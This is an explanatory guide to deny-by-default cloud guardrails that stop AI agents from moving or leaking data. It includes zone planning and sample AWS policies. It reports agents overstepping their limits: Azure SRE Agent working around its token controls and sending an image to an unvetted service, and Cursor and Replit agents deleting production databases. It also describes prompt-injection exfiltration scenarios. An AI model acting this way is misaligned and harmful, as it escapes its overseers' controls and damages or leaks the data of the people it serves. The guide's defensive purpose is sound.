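# Deny-by-default guardrails against cross-environment data movement and exfiltration in cloud deployments of AI agents

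## What the guardrails are for and what the basic terms mean

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running code and using credentials. Many organisations run agents in the cloud, on computers and storage rented from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. These agents can often reach customer records, source code and live systems, and guardrails against data movement limit where that material can go. A guardrail here is a rule that a system outside the agent enforces and that no permission granted lower down in the organisation can override. It usually blocks a whole category of movement, such as any copy from a company account to an outside account, without evaluating each action individually.

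The main harm is exfiltration, the movement of data to a place its owner has not approved. It includes accidents as well as theft. Guardrails also control movement between a company's own environments. An environment is a set of cloud resources kept for one purpose, such as development, staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system) or production (the live system).

### Agents, tools, runtimes and credentials

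An agent works in a loop. According to *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, the model plans a step, selects a tool, executes the step and updates its record of the situation. It repeats this until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as a web browser, a command line, a database query or a mail service. The model only produces text. Ordinary software turns that text into an action, and a rule can take effect at that point. Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted generator of code.

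The agent's code and tools run in a runtime, which is a container or virtual machine that gives them a walled-off space on a larger computer. To act on anything outside the runtime, the agent usually needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a service accepts as proof of identity and authority.

The rule must sit outside the agent, because a control that the agent can read, edit or imitate is a weak boundary. Microsoft gives an example in its August 2026 account of Azure SRE Agent, a product that investigates and repairs faults in running cloud systems. During an early test, the agent's short-lived token for the code-hosting service GitHub expired. The software that controlled the agent should have fetched a new one. Instead, the agent read that software's source code from a disk it could reach, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved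 the new tokens for reuse.

### How a cloud is divided

Each large provider divides its cloud into units that hold resources, and arranges the units in a tree. On AWS the unit is the account, which AWS (2025) describes as an isolation boundary for identity and access. Nothing in one account can reach another until someone explicitly allows it, so a company that keeps production and development in separate accounts has them isolated from each other by default. On Google Cloud the unit is the project. *About resource hierarchy* places projects in optional folders under a single organisation, and each level inherits policies from the one above. Azure uses subscriptions, and Microsoft's *Describe Azure management infrastructure* suggests one for production and another for development and testing. Management groups above them apply the same conditions to many subscriptions at once.

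Guardrails attach near the top of the tree. A team that administers one account or project can grant permissions inside it but cannot loosen rules set above it.

A zone is a group of resources that share the same rules for what may enter and leave. A small development environment may be a single zone, while a production environment might keep its payment records in a separate zone.

### Three ways for data to leave

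The most familiar route is a network connection, where code in the runtime sends the data to an outside address. A firewall can block this, and so can an egress allowlist, a list of the outside destinations a runtime may contact.

Data can also leave through a call to the cloud provider's API, the interface programs use to control cloud services. *Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails*, a Google Cloud article (Bhangale, 2026), describes an agent that uses such a call to copy data directly from a dataset in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, to a project outside the company. The records move within Google's systems, and only a short request to BigQuery leaves the agent's runtime. The agent may need to contact BigQuery many times a day for legitimate work, and the request looks to a firewall like ordinary encrypted traffic to an approved service.

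The remaining route is a tool the agent is allowed to use, such as email. The mail service is an approved destination, but a message can still go to the wrong recipient or contain data it shouldn't. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that sensitive data can cross a boundary even when every tool call matches what the user wanted, because material that one tool reads flows into the arguments of another. For example, an agent asked to send a colleague a summary of an incident might include a password it found in the logs.

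A control on one of these routes does little to protect the others. For example, an organisation with a careful egress allowlist can still lose a whole dataset through a single copy command.

### A leak and a deletion that nobody intended

Azure SRE Agent also provides a clear example of accidental exfiltration. The agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert, but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, posted the image there and read back the text. According to Microsoft, no attacker was involved. The image was a test image, but the same steps would have sent a customer's data to an unvetted company that might have kept a copy in its logs. The agent's prompt prohibited this, but the network allowed it. Microsoft has since redesigned the system so that outbound connections fail unless a rule permits them.

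Movement between environments can go wrong in much the same way. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, written in the following days, that the agent was doing a routine task in staging. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live data on the volume and the backups that Railway stored there.

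PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains, but it had authority over everything in the account. Crane blames Railway for offering no way to narrow a token's permissions. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's reply by Abdelwahab, says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts agree that the token was valid and that Railway's API therefore carried out the request, as it would have for any automated script. Railway later recovered the data, which Crane did not yet know when writing, and now delays such deletions by 48 hours.

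This was damage, not exfiltration, because no data moved. It is relevant to data movement because mostly names and instructions separated staging from production, and the same token worked in both. That token would probably have allowed data to be copied out of production as readily as deleted.

In an earlier case, which Fortune (2025) reported that July, an agent on Replit, a service for building software by conversing with a model, deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. SaaStr, the business-software community that owned the data, said that development and production shared one database and that the agent altered code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit then separated the databases and confined its agent to development by default.

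### Hijacked agents, mistaken agents and stolen credentials

The agents in these cases mistakenly pursued a legitimate task in a harmful way. A guardrail has to work just as well against a hijacked agent or a stolen credential.

A hijacked agent follows the instructions of someone who has no right to give them. Attackers usually hijack agents through prompt injection. Garby and Gordon (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* that this happens when a model obeys data it should only have read. In Dehghantanha's example, a coding assistant setting up a popular software project finds a line in the project's description file telling AI systems to download and run a certain program. The attacker only needs to write something the agent will read, and can do so without access to the victim's systems. Dehghantanha's survey finds that cleaning the input and marking off untrusted text both help, but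 neither is reliable yet.

A thief who steals an agent's working credential can use it from another machine, where the limits on the agent's runtime have no effect. The defence then has to be on the cloud's side, in a data perimeter, which is a set of guardrails that let only trusted identities reach trusted resources from expected networks. An egress allowlist does not reliably stop the credential from leaving, because, as Microsoft notes, the places a thief would send it, such as GitHub, are often places the agent has to reach for its work.

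An injected command and a mistaken one can be identical when they execute, as Microsoft also observes. This is a strong argument for blocking whole classes of data movement, since the rule does not depend on working out why the agent acted. For the same reason, the rule also blocks useful transfers in those classes. Microsoft expects better models to make mistakes rarer, but not to reduce the damage a mistake can do, so the guardrails are still needed.

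### Why permission to read is not enough

Cloud providers already have a permission system, identity and access management (IAM), which controls which identities may perform which actions on which resources. Security teams try to give each agent only the permissions its work requires. This is sound practice and would have helped PocketOS, but an agent that answers questions about customers still needs permission to read customer records.

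A leak also involves writing the data somewhere, and if the destination belongs to an outsider, the outsider decides who may write there. In the earlier BigQuery example, the company has given the agent's identity permission to read the dataset, and the owner of the outside project can give the same identity permission to write. Both permissions are valid, so IAM allows the copy. Blocking it requires a rule that considers the source and destination together and bars data inside the company from going to a resource outside it. According to Bhangale, Google's VPC Service Controls applies such a rule by checking which project the destination belongs to.

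*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this gap long before cloud computing. In its example, a customer gives data to a service program written by someone else. Even if the system prevents all unauthorised access, the program can still leak that data. Unlike wrong results, such a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing these leaks the confinement problem.

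Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson thought it quite impractical to bar a program from calling any other. The alternative was to let a confined program call others if each was either trusted or itself confined. The same condition works well for an agent that calls tools and other agents. Lampson also sorted possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels hold data that an outsider can read later, much like the copy to an outside project. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service in Lampson's example or email today, have to carry some information out. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed, were never designed to carry information. Guardrails in the cloud mostly address storage and legitimate channels. Closing covert channels can be expensive, and Lampson suggested that a customer who could accept some leakage might just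 limit how much information those channels carry.

Two years later, in 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder used the phrase "putting strings on information" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* to mean controlling data after its release to someone entitled to see it. For instance, a tax adviser may see a client's income but should not be able to pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They found that few computer systems at the time had such controls and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

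### Two meanings of deny by default

The same paper contains the classic argument for refusing access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle fail-safe defaults and credited it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argued that a mistake in a system based on a list of permissions tends to block legitimate access, which people soon notice, while a mistake in one based on a list of prohibitions tends to allow access that should be refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

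"Deny by default" can refer to two different arrangements. In the strict sense, everything is closed except what a rule opens. The US government security control reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* applies this to inbound and outbound network traffic. In the looser sense, the organisation leaves the system open but has a rule that blocks certain categories of action outright, more precisely called a class-wide deny. Tenable's *CCI 002080* lists a US defence requirement that accepts either policy, "allow-all, deny-by-exception" or "deny-all, permit-by-exception", for connections to external systems.

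In AWS, a deny-by-default system is easy to confuse with an open system that has some prohibitions. A service control policy (SCP) is an organisation-wide limit on what the organisation's own identities may do. AWS's *SCP evaluation* describes SCPs as deny-by-default because an action needs an explicit allow at every level from the top of the organisation down to the account. But AWS also attaches a policy called FullAWSAccess to every level, and it allows everything. If a company keeps that policy and adds prohibitions, which AWS calls the deny list strategy, its SCPs block only what it has prohibited. Under the allow list strategy, the company replaces FullAWSAccess with a list of approved services, and its SCPs block everything else.

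A strict rule interrupts more work than class-wide denies do. It keeps a new cloud service or a new source of software packages out of reach until someone approves it, and an agent that needs it has to stop or find another way. Class-wide denies require whoever writes them to think of every category that matters, which is hard with agents, as the text-recognition incident shows. Few people would have thought to put a free image-reading website on a list of forbidden destinations, but an allowlist would have blocked it even if nobody had heard of it.

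However, AWS warns that a strict policy relying only on allow statements can permit more than the organisation intended, because a broad allow can override a narrower one. An explicit deny overrides any allow, including one further down the tree. Rules on data movement can combine the two approaches. For example, a rule might deny every write to an outside account apart from a few recorded exceptions. This is a class-wide deny because it leaves all other actions alone, but it is strict within its class because it also blocks writes to outside accounts that nobody has considered. Anyone judging a claim that a system is deny by default therefore needs to know which actions and destinations the default covers.

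## Choosing what to protect and which movements to forbid

Before an organisation can write a deny-by-default rule, it has to decide which movements of data the rule covers. The usual method is to divide its resources into zones, which security engineers call segmentation, and decide for every pair of zones whether data may pass from one to the other. Segmentation was originally meant to stop an intruder in one system from moving to the next, and since 2022 the White House budget office has required US federal agencies to "meaningfully isolate environments" for that reason.

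CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes the work in four phases: choose the resources to separate, find what they depend on, choose the policies and deploy them. For agents, the planning breaks down into five steps:

1. Make an inventory of data, agents and identities.
2. Pick the crown jewels, the few workloads or data stores whose loss would do the gravest harm.
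3. Group resources into zones.
4. Record the flows that already exist between zones.
5. Mark each directed pair of zones as forbidden or as allowed on conditions.

### Taking the inventory

The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) starts with lists of data, applications, assets and services, and of the people and "non-person entities" that use them. Agents are non-person entities. An agent's entry should give its owner, runtime, tools and each credential it can reach.

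The inventory should also state what each credential can do, which may be more than its creator intended. PocketOS created its token to manage web domains, and an inventory that recorded only that purpose would have made the token look harmless.

Agents also make an inventory go out of date faster because they can pick new tools and services while they run. *Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, recommends an approved list of the tools, models and data sources that agents may use. Owners should review the list whenever the model, prompt, tools or permissions change.

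### Picking the crown jewels

Making every asset withstand an attack would cost too much, according to *Crown Jewels Analysis* by MITRE, a US non-profit that runs government-funded research centres. An organisation therefore has to identify the assets its mission depends on.

Kertzner, Carter and Hahn (2022), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, explain how to choose what to protect in equipment such as power and cooling systems. Analysts list the organisation's objectives, then the tasks behind each objective, the system functions behind each task and the assets behind each function. They score every dependency on a four-level scale from total mission failure to negligible loss, then simulate the failure of one or more assets. In one example, the failure of a gateway between the office network and the control equipment stops staff from monitoring electricity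 distribution, which could make the supply less safe. Analysts need to interview managers, engineers and operators, because often no one person understands all the dependencies.

This method finds assets whose failure would stop the work. It can miss data that is dangerous to copy, because copying a database doesn't stop it from running. An old backup of customer records might score low because no daily task uses it, yet a thief could find it nearly as valuable as the live database. For data movement, the organisation should ask separately how much harm would follow if someone copied an asset, altered it or destroyed it. The main risk is copying for identity documents and alteration for a payment ledger. The rating should be the worst of the three answers, because averaging them would understate the risk of an asset that is dangerous in only one way.

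The Cloud Security Alliance would also protect the systems that issue identities, store secrets and sign software. An attacker who controls one of these can often get valid access to everything else.

CISA suggests that organisations may want to begin enforcement with resources that are easy to separate and move to high-value ones once they have experience. This order is reasonable for ordinary systems, but it leaves high-value resources exposed for longer, which is harder to justify if agents can already reach them. An organisation can still choose its high-value resources at the outset and draw the zones around them, even if it tests its first rules elsewhere.

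### Drawing zones and recording flows

Two resources belong in the same zone if the same rules suit every movement into and out of both. Development and production usually need different rules, and CISA lists separating them as a common use of coarse segments. An agent that reads web pages or runs untrusted code needs its own zone because of the risk of prompt injection. The Cloud Security Alliance advises stricter separation for agents with more autonomy, more powerful tools, more sensitive data or actions that are hard to reverse.

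The next step is to record which data already moves between the zones, under which identity, for what purpose and with whose approval. CISA suggests building a first list from observed communications and then checking that it is complete. Observation can miss flows that occur only during a yearly audit or a recovery exercise, so the owners of each system should also review the list. (A later section covers how to observe flows before enforcing rules.) NSA recommends tagging API access separately where possible, which helps reveal copies like the one in the earlier BigQuery example.

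Existing data flows may include some that should be forbidden, so an organisation that approved every flow it observed could write past mistakes into its access rules. In NSA's illustrative scenario, the mapping reveals several unapproved connections, and staff investigate them before writing the rules.

The map should show which way data moves, regardless of which side opened the connection. When a production service looks up a customer record, the query moves from production to the record store and the answer moves back. These two flows need different conditions.

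With *n* zones, there are *n*(*n* − 1) directed pairs. The organisation forbids data movement across every pair by default and allows it only for a stated purpose and under stated conditions. Those conditions can start with the three tests in AWS's data perimeter, which cover identity, resource and network. For agents, it helps to add limits on the kind and amount of data that may cross.

### An example with five zones

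Suppose an online lender uses one agent to write code and another to answer applicants' questions. It has five zones:

- **A**, the sandbox where the coding agent runs
- **D**, development
- **P**, production, which includes the support agent
- **C**, the crown jewels, here the applicants' identity documents and bank details
- **O**, everything outside the company

Five zones give 20 directed pairs, and the lender allows nine of them under certain conditions. For simplicity, the example assumes that each agent's model runs inside the agent's own zone. If an outside company hosted the model, every prompt would be a flow to O.

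| Flow | Purpose | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A to D | Submit code | Only as a proposed change to the code repository, which a person must approve |
| A to O | Request software packages and documentation | Only to sites on the egress allowlist, with no file uploads |
| D to A | Supply code to work on | Only the repository the task needs, with invented test data and no credentials for other zones |
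| D to P | Release new versions | Only through the automated release system, after tests and a person's approval; no agent holds its credentials |
| P to C | Look up or update an applicant's file | Only from one named service, using fixed operations on one file at a time, with no deletions |
| C to P | Return the result | Only the fields the operation needs, with a daily cap on the number of files |
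| P to O | Reply to applicants | Only to the logged-in applicant, about that applicant's own file |
| O to A | Deliver packages and documentation | Only in response to the sandbox's requests, from allowlisted sites, after a malware scan |
| O to P | Receive questions and documents | Only through the public web service, after login, with limits on file type and size |

The lender forbids the other eleven movements: A to P, A to C, D to C, D to O, P to A, P to D, C to A, C to D, C to O, O to D and O to C.

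Some of these deny rules will be inconvenient. Because P to D is closed, engineers cannot copy real applications into development to reproduce a fault, so they have to use invented data or investigate inside production. O to D is also closed, so outside packages reach development only through the sandbox and a code review.

The Cloud Security Alliance gives a similar example, in which a coding agent can reach a code repository, a ticketing system, a package registry, a gateway to its model and approved documentation, but has no automatic route to production databases, secrets stores or the systems that sign software.

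### Chains of allowed flows

The lender's rules forbid C to O but allow C to P and P to O, so data from the crown jewels can still leave through production. All eleven forbidden pairs have an indirect route like this. Seven take two steps (such as O to P to C), three take three, and C to D takes four (C to P to O to A to D). If the conditions blocked nothing, data from any zone could eventually reach any other.

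The denies are still useful because they reduce the number of routes. With all 20 pairs open, data could travel from C to O by sixteen routes that never visit a zone twice: one direct, three through one other zone, six through two and six through three. With the eleven denies in place, only the route from C through P to O remains. The lender can concentrate on the conditions for the C to P and P to O flows. At least one of those conditions has to stop any data that should stay inside.

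Conditions that look sound separately can allow a leak when combined. Suppose the lender implemented C to P by checking only that the request came from the right service, and P to O by checking only that the recipient had logged in. The support agent could then fetch one applicant's file and send it to another applicant without breaking either rule. To prevent this, the system has to check that the reply goes to the applicant whose file the agent fetched. Production is the intermediary, so by Lampson's condition it must be trusted or confined.

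Chains also run inward and threaten the integrity of the crown jewels. On the route O to P to C, an applicant could hide instructions in an uploaded document, and the support agent might follow them when it updates a file. On the only other inward route, O to A to D to P to C, a malicious package could influence the coding agent's work and end up in a release.

Dehghantanha draws attacks on agents as a graph, labels each arrow with a technique and its preconditions, and marks where a defence could break the path. The lender can mark up its own map the same way, listing every route to and from C and the condition that should stop each misuse. Telling the support agent in its prompt to discuss only the current applicant's file does not count as a condition.

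### What changes when one flow closes

Closing A to O to contain the coding agent does not remove the route from C to O, and every zone can still reach every other through some chain of movements. It does force anything leaving the sandbox to go through development and production, and so through a code review and a release approval. The lender then has to deliver packages to the sandbox from a prepared store, because even a request for a package sends something out.

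Closing P to O has a much larger effect, because it stops anything in production or the crown jewels from reaching the sandbox, development or the outside world. But it also stops the lender from replying to its applicants, so this option suits only a production system that serves no one outside the company.

Closing the path from C to P keeps everything in C from leaving, while production can still add to it. This would work well for an archive or an audit log, but not for files that the support agent has to consult.

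Narrowing a flow is often the better choice. Suppose the support agent needs to know only whether an applicant's income is above a threshold. If C returns yes or no instead of the file, each answer carries at most one bit. A cap of 10,000 answers a day then limits what they can reveal to 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, a day. The chain from C to O still exists, but moving a collection of scanned documents through it would take a very long time. This approach is less flexible, since someone has to build a new operation each time the agent needs a different kind of answer.

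### How fine the zones should be

Coarse zones are easier to manage but leave more exposed when something goes wrong inside one. CISA describes this trade-off and leaves the balance to each organisation. In the lender's map, production is a single zone, so an attacker who takes over the public website may be able to reach the service that reads applicants' files. The lender could move that service into its own zone. Data from C would then have to cross another boundary to reach the public side of production, and the lender could set a further condition at that boundary.

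Adding a sixth zone raises the number of directed pairs from 20 to 30. Ten zones have 90 pairs, and fifty have 2,450. The default blocks forbidden pairs without extra work, but each allowed flow needs conditions, an owner and regular review. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that very fine rules, such as those for individual processes, can block legitimate software changes and lead teams to make broad exceptions. With many such exceptions, a detailed zone map may protect less than a simpler one that people follow.

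The Alliance advises starting with default deny between large zones, then adding identity-based rules and keeping the finest rules for the most critical assets. One organisation that CISA worked with also started with broad divisions, separating its data centre, servers and users before looking for places that needed finer boundaries. AWS likewise suggests that an organisation with a data perimeter can give developers fairly broad permissions at first and narrow them once a workload is well defined.

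A practical test for splitting a zone is whether the organisation can name a movement inside it that it wants to forbid. The lender can, because it does not want its public website to read applicants' files. If nobody can name such a movement, the split adds rules for little benefit.

### Signs of a bad map

A flow without an owner is an early warning sign. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping a list of unknown and unowned flows, and uses the term "trust debt" for connections that outlast their original purpose. A team can't decide what conditions to put on a flow if nobody can explain why it exists.

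Shared credentials are more serious because a token that works in two zones, as at PocketOS, leaves little separation between them. In May 2026, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on agents. The guidance recommends giving each agent a distinct identity, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. Separate identities also let investigators see which agent moved the data.

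An agent that belongs to two zones can move data between them, even if it uses a different credential in each. Suppose the lender let its coding agent read production records while investigating a fault. The records would enter the agent's working memory, and the agent could include them in its next code submission. This would not trigger any rule between P and D, because the data would have moved inside the agent. The lender should instead use two agents and control what one may pass to the other.

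Shared services can have the same effect. If every zone can write to and read from one logging system, data can pass between any two zones in two steps. Narrower access can also be enough, for example if the crown-jewel store writes detailed logs that developers can read. The Cloud Security Alliance lists logging, backup, software build systems and the domain name system among the services that attackers use to cross boundaries, and recommends protecting them as assets in their own right. On the lender's map, a shared logging system would therefore need to be a sixth zone, with conditions on what each of the other five may write to it and read from it.

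## Forbidding cross-boundary API calls on Amazon Web Services

Some of the movements that the lender forbids take only one request to a cloud provider's API, like the BigQuery copy described earlier. AWS lets organisations write policies that refuse such calls because of who owns the destination. Five kinds of policy can apply to the same request:

- An identity policy grants permissions to a user or a role. A role is an identity that people or software take on temporarily, and agents on AWS usually act through one.
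- A resource policy sits on a resource and lists who may use it. A common example is the policy on a bucket, which is a container for files in AWS's S3 storage service.
- An SCP limits what the organisation's own identities may do.
- An RCP limits who may use the organisation's own resources.
- An endpoint policy limits the requests that pass through a VPC endpoint, a private connection from a company's virtual network (its virtual private cloud, or VPC) to an AWS service.

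SCPs and RCPs limit permissions but never grant them. Administrators attach them to the whole organisation, an organisational unit (a group of accounts) or a single account.

### How AWS decides a request

In its guide to policy evaluation, AWS (2025) describes how it decides a request within a single account:

1. AWS starts from refusal, except for the account's root user, who has full access by default.
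2. It collects every policy that applies and looks for a matching Deny statement. If it finds one, it refuses the request and stops.
3. It looks for an allow in the RCPs. AWS attaches a policy called RCPFullAWSAccess at every level, and nobody can detach it, so there is always an allow here.
4. It looks for an allow in the SCPs. Under the deny list strategy, FullAWSAccess provides one.
5. It looks for an allow in the identity policy or the resource policy. For most resources, either is enough.
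6. If the role has a permissions boundary or a session policy, which are optional caps on a role or on one period of its use, those usually have to allow the request too.

An explicit deny wins because of the second step. AWS searches all the policies for a deny before it considers any allow.

Omitting a permission from an agent's policies can be a weaker barrier than explicitly denying it. Within one account, a resource policy that names the agent's current session can grant access even if the role's identity policy, permissions boundary and session policy contain no matching allow. A bucket's owner could therefore grant an agent access that its team meant to withhold. An explicit deny in any of those three policies would still block that access.

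When the caller and the resource belong to different accounts, both accounts have to allow the request. In AWS's example, a customer calling an agent in a supplier's account needs an identity policy in the customer's account and a resource policy in the supplier's. This gives little protection against a deliberate leak, because the outsider controls one of the two accounts.

AWS's list has no separate step for endpoint policies. They apply in addition to the other policies, and only to requests that travel through the endpoint.

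### The data perimeter as six rules

A data perimeter tests the identity, resource and network involved in each request. Trusted identities and resources are those in the company's AWS organisation, plus AWS services acting for the company. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* splits each test into two rules. The condition keys in the last column are facts about a request that a policy can check.

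| Test | Rule | Policy | Main condition keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted identities | Only trusted identities can use the company's resources | RCP | `aws:PrincipalOrgID`, `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService`, `aws:SourceOrgID` |
| Trusted identities | Only trusted identities can send requests from the company's networks | Endpoint policy | `aws:PrincipalOrgID`, `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService` |
| Trusted resources | The company's identities can use only trusted resources | SCP | `aws:ResourceOrgID` |
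| Trusted resources | Requests from the company's networks can reach only trusted resources | Endpoint policy | `aws:ResourceOrgID` |
| Expected networks | The company's identities can make requests only from expected networks | SCP | `aws:SourceIp`, `aws:SourceVpc`, `aws:VpceOrgID`, `aws:ViaAWSService` |
| Expected networks | The company's resources accept requests only from expected networks | RCP | `aws:SourceIp`, `aws:SourceVpc`, `aws:VpceOrgID`, `aws:ViaAWSService`, `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService` |

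The newer key `aws:VpceOrgID` covers every endpoint the organisation owns, so administrators don't have to edit the policy each time they add one. AWS recommends using the key only if every service in the rule supports it, because the rule can have unintended results for services that don't.

### Following one attempted copy

Suppose the lender's support agent reads hidden instructions in an uploaded document and then tries to copy a file from a company bucket to a bucket in an outsider's account. The lender has carelessly given the agent's role permission to read and write any S3 bucket, and the outsider's bucket policy lets this role add files.

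For a copy, S3 checks permission to read the source and to write to the destination. The agent's identity policy allows both. The company's RCP also allows the read, because the agent is a trusted identity using a company resource. The RCP doesn't affect the write, because the destination belongs to someone else. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* states that RCPs cover only resources in the organisation's own accounts.

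The SCP stops the copy by denying the write, because the destination's owner is outside the organisation. It applies to the agent's role wherever the destination is. An endpoint policy with the same condition would also block the request if it came through the lender's endpoint.

Other attempts run into different rules:

| Attempt | Rule that stops it |
|---|---|
| A thief uses the agent's stolen credential on another computer to download company files | SCP or RCP on expected networks |
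| Code in the runtime uses an outsider's credential to write to the outsider's bucket | Endpoint policy on trusted identities |
| An outsider reads a company bucket whose own policy is too generous | RCP on trusted identities |
| A production agent copies a file to a development bucket | None, if the rules check only the organisation |

An outsider's credential is a particular problem because the identity and the destination are both outside the organization, so neither the SCP nor the RCP applies. The endpoint policy helps only if there is no other network route to S3, which depends on firewalls and the other network controls covered in a later section.

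### A short policy, line by line

This SCP stops the support agent's copy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "DenyUploadsOutsideOrganisation",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "s3:PutObject",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEquals": {
        "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-exampleorgid"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

- `Version` is the version of the policy language, not the date of the policy.
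- `Sid` is a label for people who read the policy.
- `Effect` makes this an explicit deny.
- `Action` names the permission for adding a file to a bucket, which S3 also requires for the destination of a copy.
- `Resource` is an asterisk, so the statement covers every bucket in the world.
- `Condition` narrows the deny to buckets whose owner is outside the organisation. The lender replaces `o-exampleorgid` with its own organisation's identifier.

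If the outsider's account belongs to no organisation, the request has no `aws:ResourceOrgID` value. `StringNotEquals` treats a missing value as a mismatch, so the deny still applies.

The policy covers only the action it names. Other ways to send data out, such as S3's automatic replication or a message to an outside queue, use different actions, which the lender also has to add.

It also doesn't stop data from moving between the lender's own zones, because production and development belong to the same organisation. To block movement from production to development (P to D), the lender can put the zones in separate accounts and attach an SCP to the production account. Using `aws:ResourceAccount`, which identifies the account that owns the resource, the SCP would deny uploads to any account except production and the crown jewels. That stops production from pushing data into development, but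 a development identity might still pull it. The lender also needs an RCP on the production account that uses `aws:PrincipalAccount` to deny reads by development identities.

### Endpoint policies and the Deny-only question

The policy above contains only a Deny, which works for an SCP because FullAWSAccess supplies the allow. An endpoint policy containing only a Deny would probably block all traffic through the endpoint, because AWS requires an explicit allow and a custom policy replaces the endpoint's default policy, which allows everything.

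AWS's whitepaper *Building a Data Perimeter on AWS* does not address a Deny-only endpoint policy directly, so it is safer to write the allow explicitly and test the result in a spare network:

```json
{
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-exampleorgid",
        "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-exampleorgid"
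      }
    }
  }]
}
```

Both keys have to match before AWS allows the request. A foreign identity fails the test, and so does a foreign bucket.

The same logic makes a Deny too narrow. The AWS (2025) whitepaper suggests an endpoint condition that lists both keys under `StringNotEquals`. In a Deny statement, that condition is true only if the identity and the resource are both external. It would block a write to an outsider's bucket made with an outsider's credential, but not one made by the company's own agent. A policy that relies on Deny statements should use a separate one for each key.

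### Exceptions for AWS itself

A perimeter that allowed only the company's own identities and resources would disrupt ordinary work, because customers also use resources that AWS owns. For example, virtual machines download Amazon Linux packages and monitoring software from AWS's buckets. The lender's SCP covers only uploads, so it doesn't block these downloads, but an SCP that covered every S3 action would, as would the endpoint policy above.

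AWS's remedy combines an SCP with an endpoint policy. The SCP uses the `NotAction` element to exempt a particular action, such as downloading a file, and the endpoint policy then allows that action only on named buckets. Both are needed because the SCP exemption lifts the block on downloads from every outside bucket, while the endpoint policy restricts only requests that pass through the endpoint.

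AWS services also act for their customers, sometimes under the service's own identity. CloudTrail, for example, writes its API call logs to a customer's bucket this way. That identity belongs to AWS, not the lender, so the RCP on trusted identities would block it. The RCP can exempt such callers with `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService`, but it should then use `aws:SourceOrgID` to check that the service is acting for the lender's organisation, since other customers can direct the same service.

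At other times, a service uses the caller's credentials to send further requests from AWS's own network, as CloudFormation does when it builds resources from a template. A rule that allows only requests from expected networks would block these, so AWS provides the `aws:ViaAWSService` condition key to exempt them.

The same exemption would be too broad in a rule about destinations. Athena, a service for querying stored data, can write to a bucket that anyone owns. An agent allowed to run Athena queries could then send the results outside through an approved service. Service Catalog and Data Exchange also write to buckets the customer doesn't own, but those buckets belong to AWS. The lender can exempt only these two services by adding another test to the `Condition` in its SCP:

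```json
"ForAllValues:StringNotEquals": {
  "aws:CalledVia": [
    "dataexchange.amazonaws.com",
    "servicecatalog.amazonaws.com"
  ]
}
```

The deny now applies if the destination is outside the organisation and neither service is making the call. It still applies to uploads through Athena.

### Keeping agent runtimes in approved subnets

Endpoint policies protect nothing if someone can start an agent on a network without those endpoints. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for hosting agents, and it can connect a runtime to chosen subnets, which are sections of VPC. AWS's *Use IAM condition keys with AgentCore VPC settings* documents two keys for controlling this choice, `bedrock-agentcore:subnets` and `bedrock-agentcore:securityGroups`. (A security group is a set of firewall rules for a resource.) The lender can use the subnet key in an SCP:

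```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "DenyAgentsWithoutSubnets",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "bedrock-agentcore:CreateAgentRuntime",
        "bedrock-agentcore:CreateBrowser",
        "bedrock-agentcore:CreateCodeInterpreter",
        "bedrock-agentcore:UpdateAgentRuntime"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "Null": { "bedrock-agentcore:subnets": "true" }
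      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "DenyAgentsInOtherSubnets",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "bedrock-agentcore:CreateAgentRuntime",
        "bedrock-agentcore:CreateBrowser",
        "bedrock-agentcore:CreateCodeInterpreter",
        "bedrock-agentcore:UpdateAgentRuntime"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "ForAnyValue:StringNotEquals": {
          "bedrock-agentcore:subnets": [
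            "subnet-EXAMPLE1",
            "subnet-EXAMPLE2"
          ]
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The statement about other subnets denies a request if any subnet in it is not on the approved list. It does not apply to a request that names no subnet, because there is nothing to compare. The `Null` statement denies those requests.

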